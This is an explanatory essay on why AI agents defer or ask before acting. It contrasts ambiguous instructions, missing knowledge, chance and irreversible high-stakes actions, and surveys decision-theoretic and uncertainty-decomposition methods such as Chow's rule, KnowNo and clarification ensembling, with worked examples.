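# Why an AI agent should defer: unclear instructions, missing knowledge, chance and high stakes

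## Four reasons an agent might stop before acting

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database, a file system or a booking service, that let it change things as well as write about them. Its user normally wants it to proceed with the task. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the rules OpenAI writes for its models, an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Sometimes, though, acting on its own judgement is a mistake, or at least premature. Deferral means holding back in these cases, whether the agent asks a question, looks something up, seeks approval, hands the matter over or declines.

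Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old customer accounts before tonight's migration". The migration will copy the company's customer records into a new database. The agent has a working delete command, but it might have at least four reasons not to run the command right away.

"Old" may mean accounts that customers have closed, or accounts that nobody has used for years, whether closed or still open. This is instruction ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the user wants because the request has several readings or leaves out a needed detail. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites such a failure from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent deletes an entire database table when the user asks it to "get rid of" one record. The paper's own example of a missing detail is an instruction to give Sarah a bonus, in a company with more than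 one Sarah and with no amount named.

Now suppose the user has made clear that "old" means closed. Some closed accounts may still have unpaid invoices, and the agent has not checked. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the agent's lack of knowledge about the world. The answer is in the billing system, and the user may not know it either.

The migration fails unpredictably about once in fifty runs, and after a failed run the staff have to rebuild the records from the old database, where the deleted accounts no longer exist. Even if the agent knows the exact failure rate, it can't know whether tonight's run will fail. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from chance, and it remains after a predictor has learned all it can from the information it is given. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with a coin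 you have just been handed. You would learn from a thousand flips whether the coin is biased, but the next flip would be as random as before. Textbooks often describe aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but some researchers dispute that word for systems that can get more information.

The last reason can apply even when the other three don't. In this version of the example, the user means closed accounts, none has an unpaid invoice, and the new database is already running safely. The agent knows what the user asked for and what will happen, but deletion is still permanent, so one might want a person to approve it first. This case is called high stakes under certainty here. It differs from the others because there is nothing left to find out, but people who build tests for agents do treat it as a separate reason. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight situations in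 which an agent should hold back, and "high stakes" is a separate entry from "missing parameter", "ambiguous action" and "conflicting evidence".

All four reasons can apply at once, and one can turn into another. For example, if the company has a written policy on which accounts count as old, part of the ambiguity becomes a fact to look up. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) makes a coarser distinction between an assistant that acts on wrong assumptions about what the user wants and one that understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out. It recommends measures including clarifying questions to avoid wrong assumptions and control of side effects to limit the damage from mistakes in execution.

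### What the agent can do instead

An agent that does not simply run the command has roughly six options. Each changes something different.

- Clarification is a question to the user about what the user wants. It can settle which accounts "old" covers. It will not reveal unpaid invoices that the user has never heard of, and no answer alters the odds of the migration. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the question to name exactly what is missing and to state what the agent will do once it has the answer.
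- A look-up reads the billing system, or any other source, without changing it. It can settle the invoices, but it leaves the word "old" as vague as before unless somebody has written a definition down. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would also keep it short: one limited check, after which the agent either proceeds or passes the matter to a person.
- Approval is the user's consent to a stated action and its consequences. It makes no outcome likelier and no deletion less permanent; what it changes is who has taken the decision. It may expose a misreading along the way, because a user who reads "permanently delete 3,100 accounts with no login since 2023" can object to the number or to the criterion.
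- A reversible version of the action might mark the accounts as inactive, or move them to an archive for thirty days. This lowers the cost of being wrong without making the agent any less likely to be wrong. It may also fall short of the request, for instance if the law requires real deletion.
- Handing over gives the decision to somebody else, such as the database administrator. It helps where that person knows more, or has authority that the user lacks. The administrator cannot foresee the one failed migration in fifty either.
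- Declining avoids whatever harm the deletion would do. It teaches the agent nothing, and it has its own price, since the old accounts are still there when the migration starts.

Clarification and look-up are easy to confuse, because an agent does both by asking for something. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, give the example of an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks the customer for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools, and the task stalls. Another retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. Of the 19,022 step-level events the researchers examined in τ-bench, a test environment in which agents serve simulated customers, 89.1% concerned information about the world and 10.9% concerned information that had to come from the user. These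 shares come from retail and airline service with well-stocked databases, and would presumably be different for an agent that drafts a speech.

When an agent defers matters as much as how it responds. Liu and colleagues told agents to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first and then found that there was no suitable seat, which left the traveller with neither flight. An apology after the cancellation comes too late to be useful as deferral. Current agents do not reliably get this right. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each made up of a task the agent should carry out and a near-copy with one reason to hold back. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

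### The quantities researchers use

Most of the work on these reasons uses a few quantities from probability and information theory. None is difficult, but they measure different things, and much of the disagreement arises because writers have different ones in mind.

In most of this work, a probability is a degree of belief. If the agent gives 0.6 to "the user means closed accounts" and 0.4 to "the user means unused accounts", the numbers describe how strongly the evidence supports each reading, since the user has only one meaning in mind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows that equal probabilities can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 0.5 to the claim that "kichwa" means head rather than tail, and also 0.5 to a coin landing heads, although a dictionary would remove only the doubt about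 the word.

Expected loss weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose deleting the wrong accounts is a loss of 1,000 units and bothering the user with a question is a loss of 5. If the likelier reading of the instruction has a 40% chance of being wrong, acting on it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so the agent should ask. If that chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 1, less than the loss from asking. In this example, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds 0.5%. When the stakes are high but the outcome is certain, the same formula applies with a probability of 1, so the full loss and the full benefit both count.

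Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 0.6/0.4 belief about "old" has 0.97, a migration that fails once in fifty runs has 0.14, and a certain outcome has 0. Entropy doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes are, so the migration would have 0.14 bits whether a failure delayed the company by a minute or drove away all its customers.

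Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing is expected to reduce the entropy of another. Suppose an account's holder closed it last month. If "old" means closed, which the agent gives a probability of 0.6, deleting the account is certainly right. If "old" means unused for years, the agent gives deletion a 0.5 probability of being right, because the holder may have stopped using the account long before closing it and the agent has not seen the login record. Overall, the probability that deletion is right is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Once the user explains the word, the expected entropy is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 bits. The mutual information between the meaning of "old" and the right action is the difference, 0.32 bits, which is how much information the agent can expect to gain by asking the user. The other 0.40 bits depend on the login record.

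Li and colleagues do this calculation at every step of a task. They have a model propose several interpretations of the user's goal, work out which next actions each would favour, and treat disagreement between interpretations as a sign that the agent should ask the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values a clarifying question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's true goal. The kind of uncertainty that mutual information measures depends on what the formula averages over. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the older version, which averages over different settings of a model's parameters instead of different readings of a request. Mutual information then measures how much the resulting models disagree, which is a sign of missing knowledge rather than an unclear instruction.

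Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best prediction the available information allows. Suppose the task is to predict whether tonight's migration will succeed, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the available information implies a 2% chance of failure, the best prediction is "success" and the Bayes risk is 0.02. A predictor that always answered "failure" would have a risk of 0.98. The extra 0.96 is excess risk, which better training could remove.

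Bayes risk depends on the information available. Suppose an agent told to delete "old" accounts must predict whether the user wants to delete one that is open but has been idle for three years. From the instruction alone, its best guess is no, with a Bayes risk of 0.4. Once the user explains what "old" means, the risk falls to 0. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) use the term "specification uncertainty" for the expected fall in Bayes risk from revealing the user's intent. Their example is the question "Who won the race?", which a model may be unable to answer well until somebody tells it which race.

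Language models add a complication, because they can phrase one answer in many ways. As Lin and colleagues point out, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. A model asked ten times what "old" means in the user's request may produce ten different sentences, which have an entropy of 3.3 bits if each counts separately. If six of them mean "closed" and four mean "unused", the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Lin and colleagues warn that actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two commands are equivalent also depends on their consequences in the task. For example, deleting an account and deactivating it both remove it from the active list, but only deactivation can be undone.

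AUROC tests how well a score ranks cases; it is not a measure of uncertainty. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two ambiguous requests get ambiguity scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clear requests get 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an ambiguous request with a clear one, and the ambiguous request scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Vashurin and colleagues tested their specification score on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and obtained 0.66 with the smaller of two Gemma models. Given one question of each kind, the score picked out the ambiguous one about two times in three. Because AUROC depends only on order, a score can rank every request perfectly and still not show how high it must be before the agent should ask.

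### One number, two kinds, or some other sorting

Researchers disagree about how many of these reasons an agent needs to distinguish. One position is that a single confidence score is enough, meaning one number for how likely the agent's action is to be right, whatever the source of the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue along these lines, saying that if an agent has to decide now, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant. They reply that agents can often refuse, delay, or act to reduce the uncertainty, and for those cases they recommend distinguishing two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues think two are too few when a user can clarify a request, and add a third for what the request leaves open. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian start from what the next action still lacks, whether a detail, a confirmed fact or somebody's authority, rather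 than from uncertainty. Their scheme therefore covers the permanent deletion as well as the ambiguous word, while a theory of uncertainty alone has no obvious place for the deletion. The dispute is partly about whether anyone can measure these reasons separately, and partly about whether an agent that could tell them apart would, or should, act differently.

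## The view that one confidence score is enough

An agent that can only act or hold back has to compare the expected loss from each, as in the earlier example with the 0.5% threshold. The source of the doubt doesn't affect that comparison. The theory goes back to work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) allowed such a machine to refuse to read a character (a "rejection"), assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

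Researchers now call the solution Chow's rule. In the general form given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and rejects if that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting. In the simplest version, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one 1 and a rejection c, so the system should reject when its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − c, which is 0.8 when c = 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the system doesn't need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

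When nobody can say how large a loss to assign to a rejection, a company might want its system to answer as often as possible while keeping the average loss under some limit, or to make as few mistakes as possible while answering at least 90% of cases. Franc and colleagues prove that these goals lead to the same strategy as Chow's: accept the cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and reject those above it. Any score that puts cases in the same order as their expected loss is therefore enough. If a system can only answer or reject, and every rejection carries the same fixed loss, breaking the doubt down further can't improve the decision.

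A score for the action also leaves out doubts that don't affect whether the action is right. Suppose a customer closed an account in 2019 and nobody had used it for years before that. The agent may be unsure what "old" means, but deletion is right on either reading, so its confidence is high and it doesn't ask the user. A single score is also fairly easy to check, because records of past actions show which ones were wrong. About 70% of the actions with a score of 0.7 should have been right. Records rarely show whether a doubt was about the user's meaning or a missing fact.

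This assumes that the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. Later work also distinguishes two reasons for rejecting an input, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs that fit several answers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection as rejecting inputs from a region with little or no training data. Novelty didn't arise for Chow, who took the relevant statistics as known, but it does for language models, which can give a high probability to a wrong answer when the input is unfamiliar.

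### KnowNo: one threshold with a guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to use a single threshold without trusting the model's probabilities. Their system, KnowNo, plans for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

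1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different candidate actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. The system labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scores for whole sentences would depend too much on their length.
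3. Before the robot goes to work, people mark the right option in 400 example scenarios. For each scenario the researchers calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, so a high value means that the model gave the right option little credit. They sort the 400 values and choose a cut-off. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest value, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
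4. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option whose score is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.9, any option with a score of 0.1 or more survives.
5. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several do, it asks a person to choose among them, and the person can also stop the robot.

Steps 3 and 4 use a statistical method called conformal prediction, which relies on the new scenario coming from the same distribution as the 400 examples. The new scenario's value is then equally likely to land in any of 401 places in the sorted order, so its chance of landing in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. When it does, the right option is among the options left, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. The full system uses a slightly stricter cut-off, to give 99% confidence that the 85% rate holds for the particular 400 examples drawn.

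The guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are, because worse scores lead to longer lists and more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, yet KnowNo still met its 85% target when using it. KnowNo asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L, the main model in the study. Better use of the scores also reduces the number of questions. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, needed help in 81% of the kitchen trials to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

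Ren and colleagues tested several kinds of doubt. Some instructions were vague about number ("a few blocks") or position ("next to the green bowl"), some had a pronoun with two possible referents, and the microwave example also involves a fact about metal. They used the same method throughout, although in simulation they ran the attribute, number and position settings separately, each with its own distribution of scenarios. They also extended the guarantee to plans with several steps, where a robot's early actions affect what it sees later. They scored each of these plans by its least confident correct step and calibrated on whole plans. With a target of 75%, a robot sorting toy food by a person's partly stated preferences planned correctly in 76% of trials and needed help at least once in 92%. When it never asked for help, it planned correctly in 41%.

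The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration examples, the text describes the scene fully, and the robot can carry out its plan. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because the robot sometimes failed to execute the plan. The guarantee also applies only to the average success rate, so a system that succeeds in 90% of common scenarios and 40% of rare ones meets an 85% target if the rare ones make up a tenth of the total.

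The most important condition here is that the person always gives the right answer. Ren and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out human error and cases in which the person supplies information about what the robot observes. KnowNo doesn't need to identify the source of a doubt because its set-up assumes that the person can settle every doubt.

Later work has mostly kept this framework. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain, which reduces requests for help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) presents KnowNo as a way to keep risk within a bound when a system cannot independently check the model's output.

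### Three cases with the same confidence

Suppose an agent is 70% confident that it should delete a particular account. A wrong deletion costs 10, a question to the user costs 1 and a look-up costs 0.5. Deleting the account now has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, but the doubt might have any of these causes:

- The agent doesn't know whether "old" covers this account. The user can tell it.
- The meaning of "old" is clear, but the customer may have an unpaid invoice. The billing system has the answer and the user doesn't.
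- The meaning and the invoices are both clear, but the migration has become so unreliable that it fails three times in ten, and after a failure the staff would need the deleted record. Nobody can know tonight's result in advance, and the instruction doesn't allow the agent to wait for it.

Assume a relevant answer removes all doubt and lets the agent do the right thing with no further loss. An irrelevant answer leaves the expected loss of 3 in place and adds the loss from asking.

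| Source of the doubt | Act now | Ask, then act | Look up, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| A fact in the database | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the agent applies Chow's rule and treats a question as a rejection with a penalty of 1, its threshold is 90%, so it asks in all three cases. Asking is the best choice when the doubt is about what the user wants, but it is worse than acting immediately in the other two cases. KnowNo would also ask every time if its two leading options scored 0.7 and 0.3 and both passed the cut-off. Chow's rule is a poor fit because it treats a rejection as final, with a fixed penalty, whereas an agent that asks a question still has to act afterwards, with whatever doubt remains after the answer.

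If the three cases are equally common, an agent that always asks has an average loss of 3, the same as one that never asks. Always looking things up reduces the average to 2.5. The agent could also look the matter up first and ask the user only if its confidence hasn't changed. Its loss is then 0.5 when the doubt is about a fact, 1.5 when it is about intent and 4.5 when it is about chance, for an average of about 2.2. An agent that recognises the source of the doubt from the start has an average loss of 1.5.

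### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard name for what the confidence score leaves out. The value of information, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Howard in 1966, is the expected saving from learning something before choosing an action:

value of information = lowest expected cost now − average lowest expected cost after the answer

The average weights each possible answer by how likely the agent thinks it is. When the doubt is about intent, the user's answer is worth 3 − 0 = 3, or 2 after subtracting 1 for asking. When the doubt is about an invoice, the look-up is worth 3, or 2.5 after subtracting 0.5 for doing it. When the doubt is about chance, neither source is worth anything, so consulting either one leaves the agent worse off. A confidence of 70% describes the agent's current belief but not how that belief would change. In this example, it is compatible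 with any value of information from 0 to 3.

The specification uncertainty of Vashurin and colleagues is one such value, for a complete answer about the user's intent.

Real answers are often less reliable than the ones in the table. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment with Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging blocks, in which GPT-4 checked 100 plans, 45 of them invalid. It caught only seven of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected one valid plan. If each invalid plan carries a penalty of 10 and each check a penalty of 0.5, the checks avoid 70 in penalties but add 50, plus the value of the lost valid plan. At 1 per check, they aren't worth making. A newer model might well be a better checker, but the calculation would still depend on the checker's error rates, which the planner's confidence score doesn't include.

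In the case of high stakes under certainty, the agent has no doubt, but the deletion is permanent. Its confidence is 100%, so no confidence threshold will make it stop. The value of information is also zero, because no answer would change which action it thinks best. Requiring a person to approve this deletion therefore needs a reason other than doubt, such as the user's authority over a step that nobody can undo. The general form of Chow's rule could account for such a reason if its losses included a penalty for permanence, but that penalty would come from a judgement about stakes, not from the agent's confidence.

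### A separate score for each response

Defenders of scoring have a good reply to the three uncertain cases, which is that the agent can calculate a score for each option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies by case. If the cost of asking is 1 when the doubt is about intent and 4 otherwise, this version chooses correctly between asking and acting every time. Looking things up would need its own cost.

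A related method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty for rejection with the expected loss of whoever takes over. Lin and colleagues explain that the system then defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for consulting the expert. It may therefore keep a case it is very unsure about if the expert would do no better. Lin and colleagues also describe a broader measure, intervention advantage, which compares the expected result of each possible intervention with that of carrying on. Chow's rule is the special case in which the only intervention is to abstain, at a fixed payoff. A threshold on risk is optimal in that case, but it may not be for an agent, because two tasks can be equally likely to fail when a quick question would prevent one failure and nothing would prevent the other.

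This reply gives up much of the original claim, which was that one number is enough whatever the source of the doubt. The agent now needs a number for each response, and to calculate them it has to predict whether the user's answer or the billing system would change its decision. It can't do that without some representation of what its doubt is about, even if it never uses words like "ambiguity" or "epistemic". *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) goes a little way in the same direction by prompting agents for two scores, one for the action and one for how unclear the request is.

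But the defender doesn't have to accept any particular list of kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the user remembers that the customer owes money. Under a rule that sends every factual doubt to the database, the agent would never ask the user. An agent that scores its options could recognize that asking would also work, and compare the time and effort each option takes. Many doubts also mix several kinds of uncertainty, and an agent that scores responses doesn't have to sort them first. In principle, it could learn the scores from past cases in which it asked, looked something up or went ahead, without anyone labelling the doubts. However, Lin and colleagues note that the field has no standard way yet to estimate or test intervention advantage.

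A single score is still enough when an agent's only alternative to acting is to transfer the case, at a known penalty, to a colleague who can resolve it. Chow's rule gives the right answer there. Agents with more options need more than a single score. The permanent deletion also needs a score for seeking approval, which would have to include how much it matters who makes the decision. No forecast of the agent's future beliefs can supply that value.

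## The view that two kinds of uncertainty are enough

A confidence of 70% doesn't show whether the agent could do anything about the other 30%. Many machine learning researchers therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025) distinguish the two by whether learning more could, in principle, reduce the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues cite Kendall and Gal (2017) among the methods for separating them. They also cite the survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who connect the need for the distinction with the safety requirements of practical applications.

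The view is appealing because each kind of uncertainty calls for a different response from an agent. If the agent thinks tonight's migration might fail because it hasn't read the new database's documentation, it should read the documentation. If one run in fifty fails no matter what anyone knows, more reading won't help, and the agent should keep a copy of the accounts, accept the risk or decline. The two kinds also seem to cover everything, since any doubt would either disappear with more knowledge or remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves write more cautiously of "(at least) two" types.

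### Irreducible given what?

An obvious objection is that almost any doubt would disappear with enough information. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. The same objection applies to a sequence produced by arithmetic, such as one that starts from 1 and gets each new number by multiplying the last by 57 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 211. This gives 57, 84, 146, 93 and so on, which looks random but is completely predictable to anyone who knows the rule.

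Defenders of the split accept this and build it into the definition. According to Vashurin and colleagues, Sale and others argue in another 2026 paper that the distinction depends on the information available in a given setting, including which features a predictor receives and whether the user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. Once the inputs are fixed, aleatoric uncertainty is the Bayes risk for those inputs, and epistemic uncertainty is the actual predictor's excess risk.

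*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of using only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area differ in whether they sell in that time, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. It falls once the predictor also receives the location.

The same applies to the unpaid invoices. Suppose 10% of closed accounts have one, and the agent sees only the closing date and the customer's country, neither of which helps predict it. The best possible prediction for any account is a 10% chance, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and more records of the same sort wouldn't lower it. The doubt is aleatoric relative to these inputs, but it is epistemic if the agent can also read the billing system, because one look-up would settle it. Both labels are correct, but the agent can't use either to decide what to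 do until it knows which sources count as available.

For language models, the line between inputs and training is also unclear. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists adding training data and putting a few worked examples in the prompt as two ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. But the prompt is the model's input, so if the definition holds the input fixed, a longer prompt changes the problem instead of improving the predictor. A defender of the two-kinds view could reasonably treat worked examples as a kind of training. It is less clear how to classify a prompt that also contains a company policy, a search result and the user's answer to a question.

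### The entropy formula

The usual way to measure the two kinds needs several models, or several settings of one model's parameters, with a weight for how plausible each setting is. Call a setting θ and the outcome Y. The derivation has three steps:

1. Average the predictions of all the settings, using the weights, and calculate the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty, H(Y).
2. Suppose somebody revealed which θ was right. The uncertainty left would be the entropy of that setting's own prediction, H(Y | θ). Nobody has revealed it yet, so take the weighted average, E[H(Y | θ)].
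3. Subtract the second quantity from the first. The result is the mutual information between Y and θ, written I(Y; θ).

Rearranged, this gives the standard formula:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, because it would remain even if one knew the right parameters. The second term, the epistemic part, equals the average of Σ p(y | θ) log₂ [p(y | θ) / p(y)] over the settings, where p(y) is the averaged prediction. It therefore measures how far the individual predictions are from their average, and it is zero when all the settings give the same prediction. Vashurin and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues used this term in 2011 as a score for choosing which data to acquire next.

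Suppose two equally plausible models predict whether tonight's migration will fail. The table shows three cases, with entropies in bits.

| Chance of failure in each model | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0% and 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. In the last case, each model is certain, so the average is 0 and the whole bit comes from their disagreement. Perhaps one model assumes that the new database rejects accented letters and the other assumes that it accepts them. A trial run with one such record would show which model is right. In the first case, a trial run would not change the odds for tonight. A single confidence score would be 50% in every case.

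Heiss and colleagues compare these extremes to one group of doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and another group who give contradictory diagnoses. They point out that the averaged prediction is the same in both cases, but the decisions could be very different.

They also provide some of the better evidence that it helps to treat the two parts separately. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident models, uses one number to make every prediction more or less confident. It can't fix a group of models that is too confident on unfamiliar inputs and not confident enough on familiar ones. Their method, JUCAL, uses two numbers, chosen to best fit a set of examples with known answers. One adjusts each model's confidence, and the other stretches or shrinks the differences between models. On text classification tasks, JUCAL reduced a standard penalty for giving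 low probability to the right answer by up to 15%, and made the lists of plausible answers up to 20% shorter while including the right answer just as often. Five models with JUCAL could do better than as many as fifty with temperature scaling.

These are best-case results from a preliminary version of the work, on tasks with a fixed set of labels and no person available to answer questions. Shorter lists would still be useful in a system like KnowNo, because it asks for help whenever more than one option remains.

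Heiss and colleagues also explain why the raw epistemic figure is hard to interpret. Training each model on a different random sample of the data makes the models disagree more than training them all on the full set, and choices such as the learning rate affect the disagreement too. Engineers usually make these choices for other reasons, so the models may not disagree by the right amount. The bits in the last column of the table therefore depend partly on these training choices.

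Some defenders of the split also doubt the formula. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues report "various incoherencies" in using entropy and mutual information to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier is a co-author, so evidently a person can reject the formula and keep the distinction.

### Several versions of the request

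Training many copies of a large language model is too expensive to be practical. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, add that even varying only the last stage of training requires access to the model's internals, which companies often don't give. Hou and colleagues found a way around this in 2024, in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They keep one model and vary the request:

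1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the request. For "Who has won the most World Series championships in baseball?", Walha and colleagues give the versions "Which team…" and "Which player…".
2. The model under study answers each version, and the method groups answers with the same meaning, much as semantic entropy does.
3. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty.
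4. The average entropy within each version is the part that remains after clarification. Hou and colleagues call it epistemic.
5. The rest is the mutual information between the answer and the version, which measures how much the answers differ across versions. They call it aleatoric.

In an example from Walha and colleagues, the model always answers "the New York Yankees" when the question is about teams and "Yogi Berra" when it is about players. The answers to each version have an entropy of 0. Pooled with equal weights, they have an entropy of 1 bit, so the method attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity. If the model instead alternates between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio when asked about players, the total rises to 1.5 bits and the average within versions to 0.5, so the difference is still 1 bit. The user could remove that bit by clarifying the question. Removing the other 0.5 bits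 would require looking up the answer in a source such as a baseball almanac.

The calculation is the same as the one in the introduction for the account closed last month. Its result depends on which versions of the request the first model writes. The request will look clearer than it is if no version covers accounts that are unused but still open, and less clear than it is if a version relies on a far-fetched reading.

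Hou and colleagues reported accurate and reliable results on several language tasks with the models available at the time. According to Walha and colleagues, Hou's team also showed that a small model, Llama-3-8B, could produce uncertainty estimates comparable to those of larger proprietary models after being trained to write clarifications. This matters for agents because they would have to write clarifications often.

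Vashurin and colleagues have since compared the standard formula with their specification score, which also averages over clarified versions. On AmbigQA, the specification score had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67 across three set-ups, while the standard aleatoric term had 0.49 to 0.51, no better than guessing. The gap was much smaller on CoQAR-U, which pairs 1,000 questions with damaged versions of them. There, the standard term had 0.74 to 0.77 and the specification score had 0.77 to 0.79. A likely explanation is that a model's answers to a clear but difficult question can vary as much as its answers to an ambiguous one. Damaging a question makes the answers more varied, so even a crude measure of spread can detect the damage.

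### Spectral Uncertainty

Walha and colleagues kept the clarified versions but changed how the method measures the spread of answers. Grouping by meaning requires deciding whether two answers are the same or different, with nothing in between. If a model's three answers describe a temperature as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate", putting them in three groups would exaggerate the disagreement, and putting them in one would hide it.

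The Spectral Uncertainty method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and gives each pair of answers a similarity score, with 1 for identical answers. It arranges the scores in a square table, divides them by the number of answers and computes the table's eigenvalues. These add up to 1, so they can replace probabilities in the entropy formula, and physicists call the result von Neumann entropy. One large eigenvalue means the answers are nearly alike, and many small ones mean they are varied.

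For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit if the answers are unrelated (s = 0) and 0 if they are identical (s = 1). If "extremely high" and "somewhat high" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits, whereas grouping the answers would give either 0 or 1 bit.

The rest of the method follows Hou and colleagues. It calculates this entropy for all the answers together and for each version separately, and takes the difference as the ambiguity. Walha and colleagues prove that the subtraction works for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning one for which a mixture of predictions is never less uncertain than the predictions are on average. They report better estimates of aleatoric and total uncertainty than earlier methods, which they tested by using the estimates to detect ambiguous questions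 and predict which answers were right.

Graded similarity can mislead an agent about risk. An embedding might place "delete the account" and "deactivate the account" close together, so an agent undecided between them could get a low uncertainty score, even though only deactivation can be undone. The amount of computation is another limitation, since with five versions and ten answers to each, an agent would generate fifty answers before taking one step.

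### Ambiguity as an irreducible uncertainty

Both clarification methods classify ambiguity as aleatoric. Walha and colleagues justify this by saying that improving the model cannot reduce the ambiguity. They are right, since even a perfect model wouldn't know which accounts this user means by "old". But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines aleatoric uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty that no additional information can reduce. The ambiguity of "old" doesn't fit that definition, because the user could explain the word in one line. An agent that relied on the broader definition would treat the ambiguity as chance and never ask the user.

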